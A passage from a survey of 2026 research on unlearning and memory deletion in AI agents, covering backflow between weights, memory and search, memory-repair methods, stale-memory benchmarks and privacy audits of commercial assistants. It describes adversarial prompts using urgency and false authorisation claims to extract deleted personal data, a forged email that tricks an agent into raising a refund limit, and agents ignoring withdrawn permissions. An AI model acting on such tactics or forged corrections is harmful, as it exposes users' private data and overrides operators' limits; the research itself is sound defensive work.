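Most tests of unlearning question a model without memory or tools, and most tests of memory deletion assume that the model's weights never held the deleted fact. An agent that trains on its users' conversations can hold a fact in both its weights and its memory, and it may also be able to search for the fact. Several papers from 2026 study this combination. They give good evidence that agents recover unlearned facts through search, but much less evidence on how often a fact removed from the weights returns from memory, or the reverse.

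### How one place refills another

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this refilling "backflow" in *Agentic Unlearning*. Suppose the company behind Alice's assistant trains an adapter on her chats every Friday, and she asks it to forget her door code on a Monday.

1. On Monday, the company deletes her message and unlearns the code from the adapter, but overlooks a daily summary.
2. On Wednesday, a courier asks how to get in. The agent retrieves the summary, and the model copies 74200 from its prompt into the reply. Unlearning doesn't prevent this, because the model no longer needs to remember the code.
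3. That evening, the agent writes a new note saying that the courier used 74200.
4. On Friday, the company trains the adapter on the week's conversations, and the code is back in the weights.

If the company had cleaned the memory but not the adapter, the model could have answered the courier from its weights, and the agent could have saved that answer as a new note. The lineage would not link the new note to Alice's message, because it doesn't record what the model learned in training. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a retrieved note can lead the model to recall a fact the note doesn't state. For example, a note about the courier's last visit might prompt the model to produce digits that unlearning had only made less likely.

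### Cleaning memory before weights

Wang and colleagues propose a procedure called Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), which cleans the memory first so that the model doesn't relearn the fact from retrieved notes while its weights are being changed. The software puts the target memories on a blocklist that every retrieval checks, follows the lineage to summaries and other derived memories, and deletes the targets and their embeddings. It then trains the model to minimise

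avg_R[cross-entropy] + λT² avg_F[KL(p‖p₀)]

The first term is ordinary training on the retain set. In the second, p is the model's output probabilities on the forget set, and p₀ is the same for a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing. The constant λ sets how strongly the model forgets, and T smooths both sets of probabilities. The aim is to make the model uncertain about the deleted material instead of confidently wrong.

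The paper describes two ways to treat memories that draw on both deleted and retained data. Its formula removes everything derived from a deleted record. The software, as described, counts each memory's sources, deletes memories with none left, and keeps those that still have a source, marking some as outdated. If Alice's door code is deleted and a summary covers both the code and her holiday plans, the formula would delete the whole summary, including the plans. The software would keep the summary, which is safe only if something also rewrites it without the code.

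The experiments used a medical model with 8 billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries, and three sets of medical questions: MedQA, MedMCQA and MedReason. The researchers removed 100 or 1,000 questions at a time. The table shows the results of removing 100 MedQA questions. The last column measures how well an attacker can tell from the model's errors whether a question was in its training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

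| Method | Accuracy, forgotten questions | Accuracy, unseen questions | Accuracy, other medical tests | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 89.3% | 91.0% | 87.3% | 0.637 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.0% | 87.0% | 89.5% | 0.618 |
| NPO | 90.0% | 87.7% | 88.3% | 0.637 |
| SBU, memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 0.621 |
| SBU, weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 0.583 |
| SBU, both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 0.552 |

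Without any memory, the same model answers 78% of MedQA questions, so an agent that had never seen the forgotten questions could probably answer most of them too. The 73% score on forgotten questions therefore doesn't mean that the deletion mostly failed. The paper's headline 24.8% improvement in privacy comes from comparing a rescaled version of the membership score with that of one baseline. It doesn't mean that the agent disclosed 24.8% less.

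Most of the difference between SBU and the baselines must come from how each method changed the weights, because SBU's weight step alone brought accuracy on the forgotten questions down to 74.3%. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the baselines' poor results to the memory they left untouched. Cleaning the memory as well made little further difference to accuracy but weakened the membership attack. When the memory store was tested on its own, cleaning it reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions from 78% to 14% and barely changed accuracy on the retained ones.

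On MedMCQA, SBU scores 71.3% on the forgotten questions, which appears to match the 72.0% scored by an agent whose memory the researchers rebuilt from the retained data alone. However, the paper labels this comparison as using 100 forgotten questions, and every SBU figure in it is identical to the results reported elsewhere for 1,000.

The main experiments also don't measure refilling, where information deleted from one place returns from another. In a short test of storing, querying, deleting and querying again, the agent stopped retrieving the deleted items. The evidence that information returns when only one place is cleaned comes from a single supplementary case study. No experiment ran the agent through weeks of new conversations and training to see whether the deleted answers came back.

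### AUBench and its three channels

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) add search as a third channel. Their benchmark, AUBench, builds an agent environment from TOFU's fictitious authors, with a Mem0 memory and an offline collection of 800 web pages. They used gradient difference, KL-constrained ascent and NPO to unlearn ten authors from two 8-billion-parameter models, then switched on memory, search or both. Each table cell gives the score for the forgotten authors, followed by the score for the retained ones. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

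| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen3, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
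| Qwen3, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Before unlearning, Llama scored about 50 on both groups and Qwen about 43. KL seemed to make Qwen forget the most in tests of the weights alone, but this version of Qwen revealed the most once it had memory and search. A ranking of unlearning methods on bare models may therefore not hold for agents.

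Search lowered every score, including those for authors the agent was supposed to remember, so the low scores for forgotten authors aren't evidence of forgetting. With search on, Qwen gave empty answers to 24 to 58% of questions. In one example, it answered a question about an author called Raven Marais with details of someone else's childhood. The high score for Qwen with KL and both sources can't be due to search, because that agent used search on only 0.5% of questions about the forgotten authors.

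The memory's contribution is less clear, because the paper describes its contents inconsistently. According to the caption of the first figure, the memory and the web profiles "contain no record of the forget entity". But the section on building the data describes records for all 200 authors, and the results section reports that memory restored access to the forgotten facts.

The scores fit the caption better. On average, memory added about 22 points for retained authors and only 4 for forgotten ones, whereas a store that covered both should have helped with both. Notes about other authors could account for the 4 points by showing the model how such answers are usually worded. But in one example that points the other way, Qwen was asked about Marais's early life and mentioned that the author's mother was a zoologist only when memory was on. Either the store held that fact, or other notes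 prompted Qwen to recall it from its weights.

On either reading, none of the reported runs deleted anything from the memory or the web pages. They show how agents with unlearned weights behave when they have other sources, but they don't test removing a fact from weights, memory and tools together.

### Reading more than the final answer

*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the confusion about sources by putting each secret in only one place: the weights, the prompt, a text store or a database. It then searches for the secret in the agent's reasoning, tool requests, tool results, retrieved passages and final answer, and in a summary written afterwards. When the secret was in the prompt, the text store or the database, the agent leaked it in at least one of these outputs on 22 to 86% of questions. Tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE found no leaks in these cases because they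 examine only what the weights hold.

In one test, a filter removed a person's date of birth from the agent's answer, but the date was still in the database's reply to the agent. An ordinary user might never see that reply, but the agent could copy the date into its memory if it later summarizes the whole session. Filtering answers therefore does not reliably prevent a deleted fact from returning to memory.

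*K-Bench* also shows that a broken agent can easily be mistaken for one that has forgotten. In a control experiment, the researchers loaded an adapter that had never been trained on the secrets into agents that could read those secrets from the prompt or a store. The adapter disrupted the format the agents needed for calling tools. As a result, 93% of questions ended in an error, and the measured leakage was zero. The researchers found that none of twenty published methods for unlearning weights demonstrably removed the secret. They did not test secrets held in several places at once.

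### Steering an agent away from a fact or a tool

Many developers rent access to a model and can't change its weights. In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) delete the relevant memories and then add an instruction that steers the agent away from what it should forget. The target can be an object or place, a route, or a whole environment or type of task. A small language model writes the instruction. The researchers train this model by testing several candidate instructions on the agent and teaching the model to prefer the ones that work.

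In a simulated household, agents running on three different models all stopped using a forgotten object within five attempts, and their success on other tasks fell by only one or two percentage points. The agents had more trouble judging what an instruction covered. After being told to forget heating tasks, Claude 3 Haiku still put a hot mug in a cabinet, without recognizing that this required heating the mug first. In another version of the test, GPT-4o mini avoided putting things in the microwave even when the task involved no heating.

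Ye and colleagues also compared the agent with one that had never seen the forgotten information. They set tasks on a simple grid where the best route crossed the square to be forgotten. Agents crossed it in 97 to 99% of runs before the deletion and 1 to 2% afterwards, the same range as agents that had never known about it. But the adversary in this test saw only the agent's movements. The paper's sample instruction names the cabinet that the agent should forget, so a similar instruction for Alice might contain her door code, which would then go to the model with every request.

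A method called ToolDelete removes a skill instead of a fact, by changing the weights of a model that has learned to use particular tools. Xu and colleagues report that when it removed a fifth of the tools from a model with 7 billion weights, performance on those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance on the others stayed at about 73. The method does not delete files and messages from earlier tool calls, and it does not replace access control. If the shop owner wants the agent to stop issuing refunds, he can withdraw its access to the payment system, which works even if the model can still generate the call.

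### Agents that look the fact up again

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recover unlearned facts by searching. The researchers used NPO to make models unlearn well-known people from the RWKU benchmark and facts from the Harry Potter books in MUSE. They then gave the models web search and a local database that covered the same subjects. Higher scores in the table mean the model revealed more.

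| Test and model | Original, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools | After extra training, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Qwen3 4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| People, Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| People, Qwen3 8B | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Books, Qwen3 4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Books, Qwen2.5 7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

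With tools, the unlearned 8-billion-weight model revealed almost as much as the original. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, Agentic Tool Unlearning, which adds a reinforcement learning stage. The model attempts each task several times, another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the higher-scoring ones. On questions about the forgotten subject, a refusal earns 1 point, searching for the subject without exposing the answer loses half a point, and revealing the answer loses 2. On other questions, a correct answer earns 1 point and a needless refusal loses 1, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

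This training also worked when the researchers replaced several search tools with similar ones, lowering the smallest model's score from 64.0 to 46.7. But it changed the model's answers more than how often it searched. With the original tools, the smallest model still called a tool on 64% of questions about the forgotten people, down from 77%. Scores on related knowledge fell by about 5 or 6 points for the two smaller models and rose by 5 for the largest.

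### Is looking a fact up a failure to forget?

There is a good case that finding a public fact again does not count as failing to forget it. The never-saw-it standard compares the agent with a twin that never saw the fact, and the twin could search for it too. Training an agent to refuse moves it further from this standard. An agent that refuses also has to recognise the forbidden subject, and someone who notices that it answers questions about every author but one can guess whom it was told to forget. On this view, the high scores with tools show that the search tools work, but are weak evidence of what is left in the weights.

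The opposite answer makes sense when the person cares about disclosure. Someone with an old conviction may want an assistant to stop telling strangers about it, whether the assistant had stored the fact or just found it. The *Google Spain* ruling gave similar protection against searches by name. Chen, Liu and colleagues have this sort of request in mind. They consider a company that must keep certain material out of a model's answers but can't control which tools other developers attach to it, and they don't count every answer that cites a source as a failure.

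The two answers apply to different requests, so an operator has to find out whether the person wants stored copies removed or wants the agent to stop disclosing the fact. If the person only wants stored copies removed, the agent can search for the fact again but shouldn't save the result, because that would put the fact back in memory. Alice's door code shouldn't be on any public page, so if her agent finds it by searching, it probably came from her mailbox or another private store connected to the agent, and the company has probably missed a copy.

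## Experiments on withdrawn instructions and bad lessons

When Alice asks her agent to forget her door code, she wants it to behave as if it had never seen the code. Most corrections, however, require the agent to remember part of what happened. The shop owner who cancelled his refund permission in May needs the agent to remember the cancellation, because otherwise it could read an old email mentioning the permission and conclude that it still applies. Likewise, the agent with the bad travel lesson should still remember that the booking system refused the certificate, or it may try the certificate again.

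In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether remembering a mistake helps agents in two puzzle games and two simulated environments. Agents could return the environment to an earlier state after going wrong. Rewinding alone helped little and sometimes made performance worse. Agents did better when they also kept what they had learned from the abandoned attempt.

When only the source text of a withdrawn preference was removed, Yao and colleagues' agents still acted on the preference in 80% of episodes. A correction therefore also has to apply to the conclusions the agent drew from that text.

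### Overwriting, dating and deleting

Memory software can overwrite an outdated record, keep it but mark it as no longer valid, or delete it. Each method can go wrong.

If the agent overwrites "approve refunds up to €200" with "ask before every refund", it can't tell an accountant which rule applied in April. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with 100 short cases in which new evidence made an old memory outdated. When a model rewrote outdated memories in place, the agent answered 42% of questions about the past correctly. Methods that kept the old records answered 95 to 100% correctly.

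Marking a record as invalid helps only if the memory's search software uses the mark. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory systems on real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The open-source system Graphiti marked old facts as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search ignored the marks. The search's top result was current for only 35% of questions, compared with 83% when Murshed ranked valid facts first.

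Deletion can remove the wrong facts. In ERASE, a language model compares each new statement with the five most similar stored facts, then keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With a small Qwen model, ERASE deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned, and the search results no longer contained any version of 13% of the test facts. With a larger GLM model, the top search result was current 95% of the time, the highest rate among the four systems Murshed tested.

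Keeping old versions can also cause the model that reads them to answer incorrectly. Murshed compared two memory stores that returned the same current fact first for each of 468 questions. One store also returned older versions below it. The table shows how often two models answered correctly with each store.

| What the model read | Qwen2.5 14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only, no dates | 98.3% | 97.9% |
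| Current and old versions, no dates | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Current version only, with years | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Current and old versions, with years | 98.3% | 95.7% |

Showing the year solved most of the problem. Dated versions therefore suit the shop owner, who needs both the current rule and its history, but not Alice, whose code would still be stored.

Overwriting also requires the software to recognise that two statements concern the same fact. When later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, a method that matched full names gave the current answer 17% of the time, down from 97%. Looser matching raised this to 71%, or 83% when it was also applied to the question. These tests used sentences written from templates, and the newest statement was always the current one. Nguyen and colleagues warn against assuming this in real conversations.

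### How often agents rely on outdated memories

The benchmark Memora, which Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) introduce in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulates ten people talking to an assistant over a week, a month or three months. In the three-month version, each person's conversations make about 1,170 changes to what the assistant should remember, and 37% of these update or delete something. An answer's score is

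max(0, P − λ(1 − A)), with λ = n_A/(n_P + n_A)

where P is the share of required valid items that the answer includes, A is the share of obsolete items that it leaves out, and n_P and n_A are the numbers of items of each kind. Suppose an answer should include four current preferences and leave out two old ones. If it includes three of the four and mentions one of the old ones, P is 0.75, A is 0.5 and λ is 1/3, so the score is 0.58. The penalty is fairly mild. An answer that listed all six preferences, old and new, would score 0.67.

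The next table gives scores out of 100. The first three rows show models that read the conversation directly, with reasoning switched on. The last three show memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model.

| System | Remembering, 1 week | Remembering, 3 months | Recommending, 1 week | Recommending, 3 months | Reasoning, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.7 | 22.2 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 2.0 |
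| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0 | 18.1 | 43.4 | 50.8 | 8.5 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 33.9 | 11.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 52.6 | 38.5 | 2.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 1.0 |

Much of the failure comes from missing rather than outdated information. When Uddin and colleagues reviewed 25 wrong answers to remembering questions, 18 had left out part of what the agent should have recalled. Outdated preferences mattered more in recommendations, where they caused 16 of 25 errors. For the memory systems, the average penalty for obsolete memories grew from 18 points after a week to 30 after three months, out of 300 across the three tasks. For models reading the conversation directly, the penalty shrank, but only because the longer conversations no longer fitted in the context window. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones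 may do better.

People often don't announce that something has changed. In one example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. An assistant should then stop suggesting the bike, although the user never withdrew the earlier statement. The benchmark has 400 such changes. In some, the earlier fact itself changes, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In others, a change in one fact affects another, as the broken leg affects cycling. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models tested, with CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues.

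| What the question tested | Gemini, same fact | Gemini, knock-on | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, knock-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising that the memory is outdated | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Rejecting a question that assumes it still holds | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Acting on the change without a prompt | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually identified a memory as outdated when asked directly. But if the user asked for a maintenance plan "since I ride every day", it usually accepted the outdated assumption. CUPMem reviews old memories whenever new information arrives and blocks the ones that no longer hold. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, compared with 55.2% for Gemini, but it was still poor at acting on a change.

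Agents that retrieved the new information didn't always use it. LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, retrieved the new evidence for 68% of the questions about acting on a change, but failed 79% of those cases. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a similar result from a pilot in which tool-using agents failed to act on a correct fact in their context 45 to 53% of the time.

*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests how models handle withdrawn permissions and orders to stop. Each of its 350 scenarios gives a model several planned actions and lists the permissions and facts that each action depends on. When an event cancels one of these permissions or facts, the model should suspend the actions that depend on it, continue with the others, and resume the suspended ones only after someone fixes the cause. Three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights suspended at most 6% of the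 actions they should have, and only one of 3,150 runs was fully correct. Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's accuracy on individual decisions from about 50% to between 83 and 92%, but the model became worse at reporting suspicious events. All three models are small and from older families, so the results are weak evidence of how often a leading model would ignore a cancelled permission.

### Repairing what an agent built on a mistake

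In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which records the reasons for each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when it no longer has a valid reason. PACMI applies this idea to agent memory, labeling each memory as active, in need of checking, of historical interest only, or superseded. If a hotel sells out, for example, the record of its free rooms is superseded, and a claim based on that record needs checking.

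PACMI answered 99% of its test questions correctly, compared with 90% for the next-best method. Most of this gain came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Removing the step that follows dependencies raised errors from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be due to chance. Each case had only six earlier memories, so the model could usually see the new evidence anyway. The researchers also supplied the links between memories, which a real agent would have to record itself.

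Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, go further and rebuild the affected memories. Suppose the agent summarised the shop's rules while the refund permission was in force, wrote a refund skill from the summary, and used the skill to draft a standard reply to customers. When the owner cancels the permission, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Withdraw.** The software follows the lineage from the permission and takes its whole closure out of use, including the summary, the skill and the draft reply.
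2. **Plan.** It decides how to repair each item. It can rerun a calculation, have a model rewrite a text from the remaining records and the correction, or use unlearning on a trained adapter. Items that it can't rebuild stay out of use.
3. **Select.** It picks the repairs that are worth their cost.
4. **Repair in order.** It rewrites the summary before the skill, because the new skill will draw on the new summary.
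5. **Test and republish.** An item returns to use only if it passes its tests and every repaired item it depends on has passed too.

The selection step maximises

Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − λcᵢ), subject to xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever repair i needs repair j

where xᵢ is 1 if the software repairs item i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the item's value, cᵢ is the cost of repairing it, and λ sets how much cost matters. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.3. Suppose the summary has a value of 1 and costs 6 to repair. On its own it isn't worth repairing, since 1 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.8. But if the skill that needs it has a value of 5 and costs 4, the skill contributes 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8. Together they are worth 3.0, so the software repairs both. A standard graph algorithm, the minimum cut, finds the best selection exactly.

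Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure on ToolBench, a collection of records of agents using software tools, and MemoryArena, which has long tasks spread over several sessions. The table shows what share of the derived items with a planned repair returned to use. "Migration" means a tool's interface changed, so procedures written for the old version no longer worked.

| Test and event | Returned to use, MemoRepair | Returned to use, attempting every repair | Cost compared with attempting every repair |
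|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 61% |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 57% |
| ToolBench, migration | 36.5% | 38.7% | 66% |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 62% |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 76% |
| MemoryArena, migration | 17.0% | 18.4% | 64% |

MemoRepair restored over 90% of the recoverable derived items at lower cost, but most derived items were not restored. It worked better after corrections than after deletions because a correction supplies a replacement for the faulty record. After a deletion, it could not rebuild many derived items because they needed the deleted record as input.

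MemoRepair left no withdrawn item in use, which follows from its first step as long as the lineage is complete. Six existing memory systems left 70 to 94% of the affected items available. But a long chain of derived memories is cut off from its source if any one link is missing. When Zhao and colleagues removed a random 1% of the lineage links, MemoRepair left 17.7% of the affected items in use, and with 5% removed it left 61.8%.

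The paper also reports that repair improves task performance, but it calculates the performance score from the state of the memory, deducting points from any task that relies on an outdated or unrepaired item. The score therefore doesn't show that agents completed more tasks.

### Agents repeat what they have stored

A bad lesson does more damage if the agent keeps copying it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that look up records of similar past tasks before starting a new task. One agent wrote code to query hospital records, another planned a car's path and a third identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when that output was wrong. When an agent copied an error, it then saved the wrong answer, which could mislead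 it again later.

Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of deciding what to store and delete. A strict evaluator compared each result with the correct answer, while a lenient one used a language model to judge it. The deletion rule removed a record if the agent had used it several times and the resulting work was poor on average. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

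| Policy | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of correct examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store what the strict evaluator approves | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Store what the lenient evaluator approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |

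Deleting poor experiences helped all three agents when the evaluator was reliable. With the lenient evaluator, deletion made two of them worse, because the evaluator sometimes misjudged good work and removed useful records. This seriously limits the method in practice, since an agent at work rarely has the correct answer to compare with. All these results come from GPT-4o-mini.

Agents can also turn good experiences into bad lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. They had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

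Zhang and colleagues found that the models grouped unrelated puzzles together, left out the conditions under which a rule applied, and inferred rules that fit only the examples they had seen. Stronger agents with full control of their own memory had similar trouble. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 28%, peaked at 40% and fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% and fell to 48%, still above the 40% it scored without memory.

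In the same puzzle environment, agents that could choose between keeping the original records and writing lessons mostly kept the records, and were twice as accurate as agents forced to write lessons every time. Original records also let someone rebuild a lesson after discovering that it was wrong. But they contain more personal data than a well-written lesson does, so keeping them leaves more to erase.

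### Bad lessons in the weights

If an agent has trained on a bad lesson, correcting its text memory leaves the weights unchanged. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), was an early test of whether unlearning can help. They trained image classifiers and language models on data that included deliberately corrupted examples, then tried to remove their effects with several unlearning methods. None reliably removed the damage, even with a fairly large computing budget.

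Zhao and colleagues' newer experiment is closer to an agent's situation. They took an adapter that enabled a model with 7 billion weights to use software tools, and tried to remove skills that were no longer valid. They compared three approaches: unlearning the skills in the adapter using a method called LUNE, repairing only the stored memories, and doing both.

| Method | Invalid skills suppressed in the weights | Later actions using invalid information |
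|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unlearning only | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| Memory repair only | 12.5% | 0% |
| Both | 86.4% | 0% |

Unlearning alone failed because the agent could still read its old notes. Memory repair alone stopped the agent from using outdated notes, but the adapter still held the skills. Retraining the adapter suppressed 91.8% of them but took more than eight times as much computation as LUNE. The researchers don't claim that unlearning fully erased the skills, and the experiment didn't test whether further training could restore them.

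Instead of removing a false fact, a developer can try to replace it. ROME, a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), changes a single layer of the model. In simplified form, it replaces the layer's weights W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

where k is the layer's input when the model reads about the subject and v is the output that leads to the new answer. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. An input at right angles to k produces the same output as before, which protects unrelated facts. But it can also leave the consequences of the edit unchanged. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a question about landmarks in Paris may never produce the input k, so the model may still list the tower.

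Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this with 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The editing methods often failed to update related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* that repeated edits also damaged abilities such as reasoning. These studies used models that are now old. Still, Chao and colleagues' results suggest that stating a fact in the prompt isn't always enough either, since models that could read about a change often missed its consequences.

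### Who may correct an agent

A false correction is a bad lesson. If someone emails the shop's agent falsely saying that the owner has raised the refund limit to €2,000, an agent that accepts the message may pay out money and save the new limit for next time. Xiong and colleagues' findings suggest that it would repeat the mistake in similar cases.

Abouzahra proposes treating messages differently according to what they would allow. The agent obeys an order to stop or a withdrawal of permission even if it can't fully verify the sender, but it never accepts a new permission from such a sender. If an unverified message says that a fact has changed, the agent reports the message and carries on as before. To restart suspended work, someone with verified authority must fix the specific problem that stopped it. For example, new evidence can't restore a cancelled permission. Under the same rules,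 a permission that one agent passes to another ends when the first agent loses its own, but a permission that the owner gave the second agent directly remains valid.

This is sensible for refunds, because asking the owner unnecessarily usually does less harm than paying a thief. But anyone who can send the agent a plausible message could stop its work, which would be dangerous if the agent were ordering medicine, for example.

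There is little evidence for these safeguards. Abouzahra wrote a program that tried to carry out every action regardless of what had changed. It broke the rules in all 30 test scenarios, but in none when a separate check blocked forbidden actions. However, the check could read the simulator's true state, and every message had a reliable label showing whether its sender was verified. The test therefore doesn't show that an agent can recognise a forged message.

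Keeping old versions offers some protection if the system accepts a false correction. Murshed points out that a fact that was only marked invalid can be recovered after a mistaken update, but an overwritten one can't. This matters even more for a procedure like MemoRepair, where one false correction would withdraw everything derived from a true record. An operator can keep the withdrawn items until the owner confirms the correction, but not data that someone has a right to have erased without delay.

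## Audits of products in use

In the experiments on memory and weights, researchers could inspect and modify the systems they tested. They can't do that with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they either read the data that the companies release to their users, or give a product some information, delete it and try to get it back.

### Who decides what the assistant saves

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied copies that ChatGPT users had requested and donated. These files record each time ChatGPT called the tool that manages its saved memories, and they contained 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user, and 28% contained personal information.

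*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same split for 7,051 memory updates in ChatGPT. Only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user.

Both studies used records of real conversations, so they are good evidence of how assistants create memories, although people who donate their chats may not be typical. The studies matter for deletion because users can't ask an assistant to remove entries they don't know about. Alice may remember asking hers to save a door code without knowing what else it saved. The records don't show whether any data remains after a user deletes it.

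### How much of the memory users can see

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people with 83 attributes each, such as a home address, a medical condition and a drinking habit, and gave these to free accounts in two ways. In ordinary chats, the invented user mentioned the attributes while asking for help with everyday tasks. In the others, the user pasted in a text containing the attributes and phrases such as "remember", then asked for help with it. A program typed the messages into the products' websites in about 3,800 sessions during June and July 2026.

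The researchers tested the product first with all memory on, then with the chats deleted but the saved memories kept, and finally with both deleted. They asked what the product remembered about the user, and then asked about each attribute directly. They also tried to extract each attribute with three kinds of adversarial prompt: a task that required the attribute, an urgent demand to complete a sentence, and a story that combined urgency with a false claim to be authorised.

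The next table shows the share of attributes revealed after ordinary chats, once the researchers had deleted the chats but not the saved memories.

| Product | Listed on the memory page | Revealed by a general question | Revealed by direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | None | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | None | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
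| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

On average, the memory pages listed about half as many attributes as direct questions revealed, a gap of 21 percentage points. With the pasted text, the gap was 25.5 points. Much of the average gap comes from Gemini and Copilot, which listed nothing after ordinary chats. Claude had no gap after ordinary chats and a 3.6-point gap after the pasted text.

These figures probably overstate how much the products had stored. An attribute counts as stored if the product revealed it at least once, so one lucky guess in several attempts is enough. ChatGPT revealed 71% of the attributes at least once, but only 35% of its individual answers to direct questions were correct.

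A gap between what users can see and what a product remembers is still plausible, because OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, including some from sources that it doesn't display individually. Anthropic, by contrast, tells users that its memory settings list everything Claude remembers. A user who relies on an incomplete list to choose what to delete will miss some memories, though deleting everything could still remove them.

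### What the companies say deletion does

All five companies at least partly separate deleting chats from deleting saved memories. The table summarises their current help and policy pages for personal accounts.

| Product | What deleting chats leaves behind | Stated time to erase deleted chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Separate saved memories | Within 30 days |
| Gemini | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years | About two months, and up to six months for backups |
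| Copilot | Saved memories, which have their own "Delete all memories" button | No period given |
| Claude | Memory entries created from the chats | Within 30 days |
| Replika | Users can't delete the whole message history without deleting the account | No period given for separate deletion |

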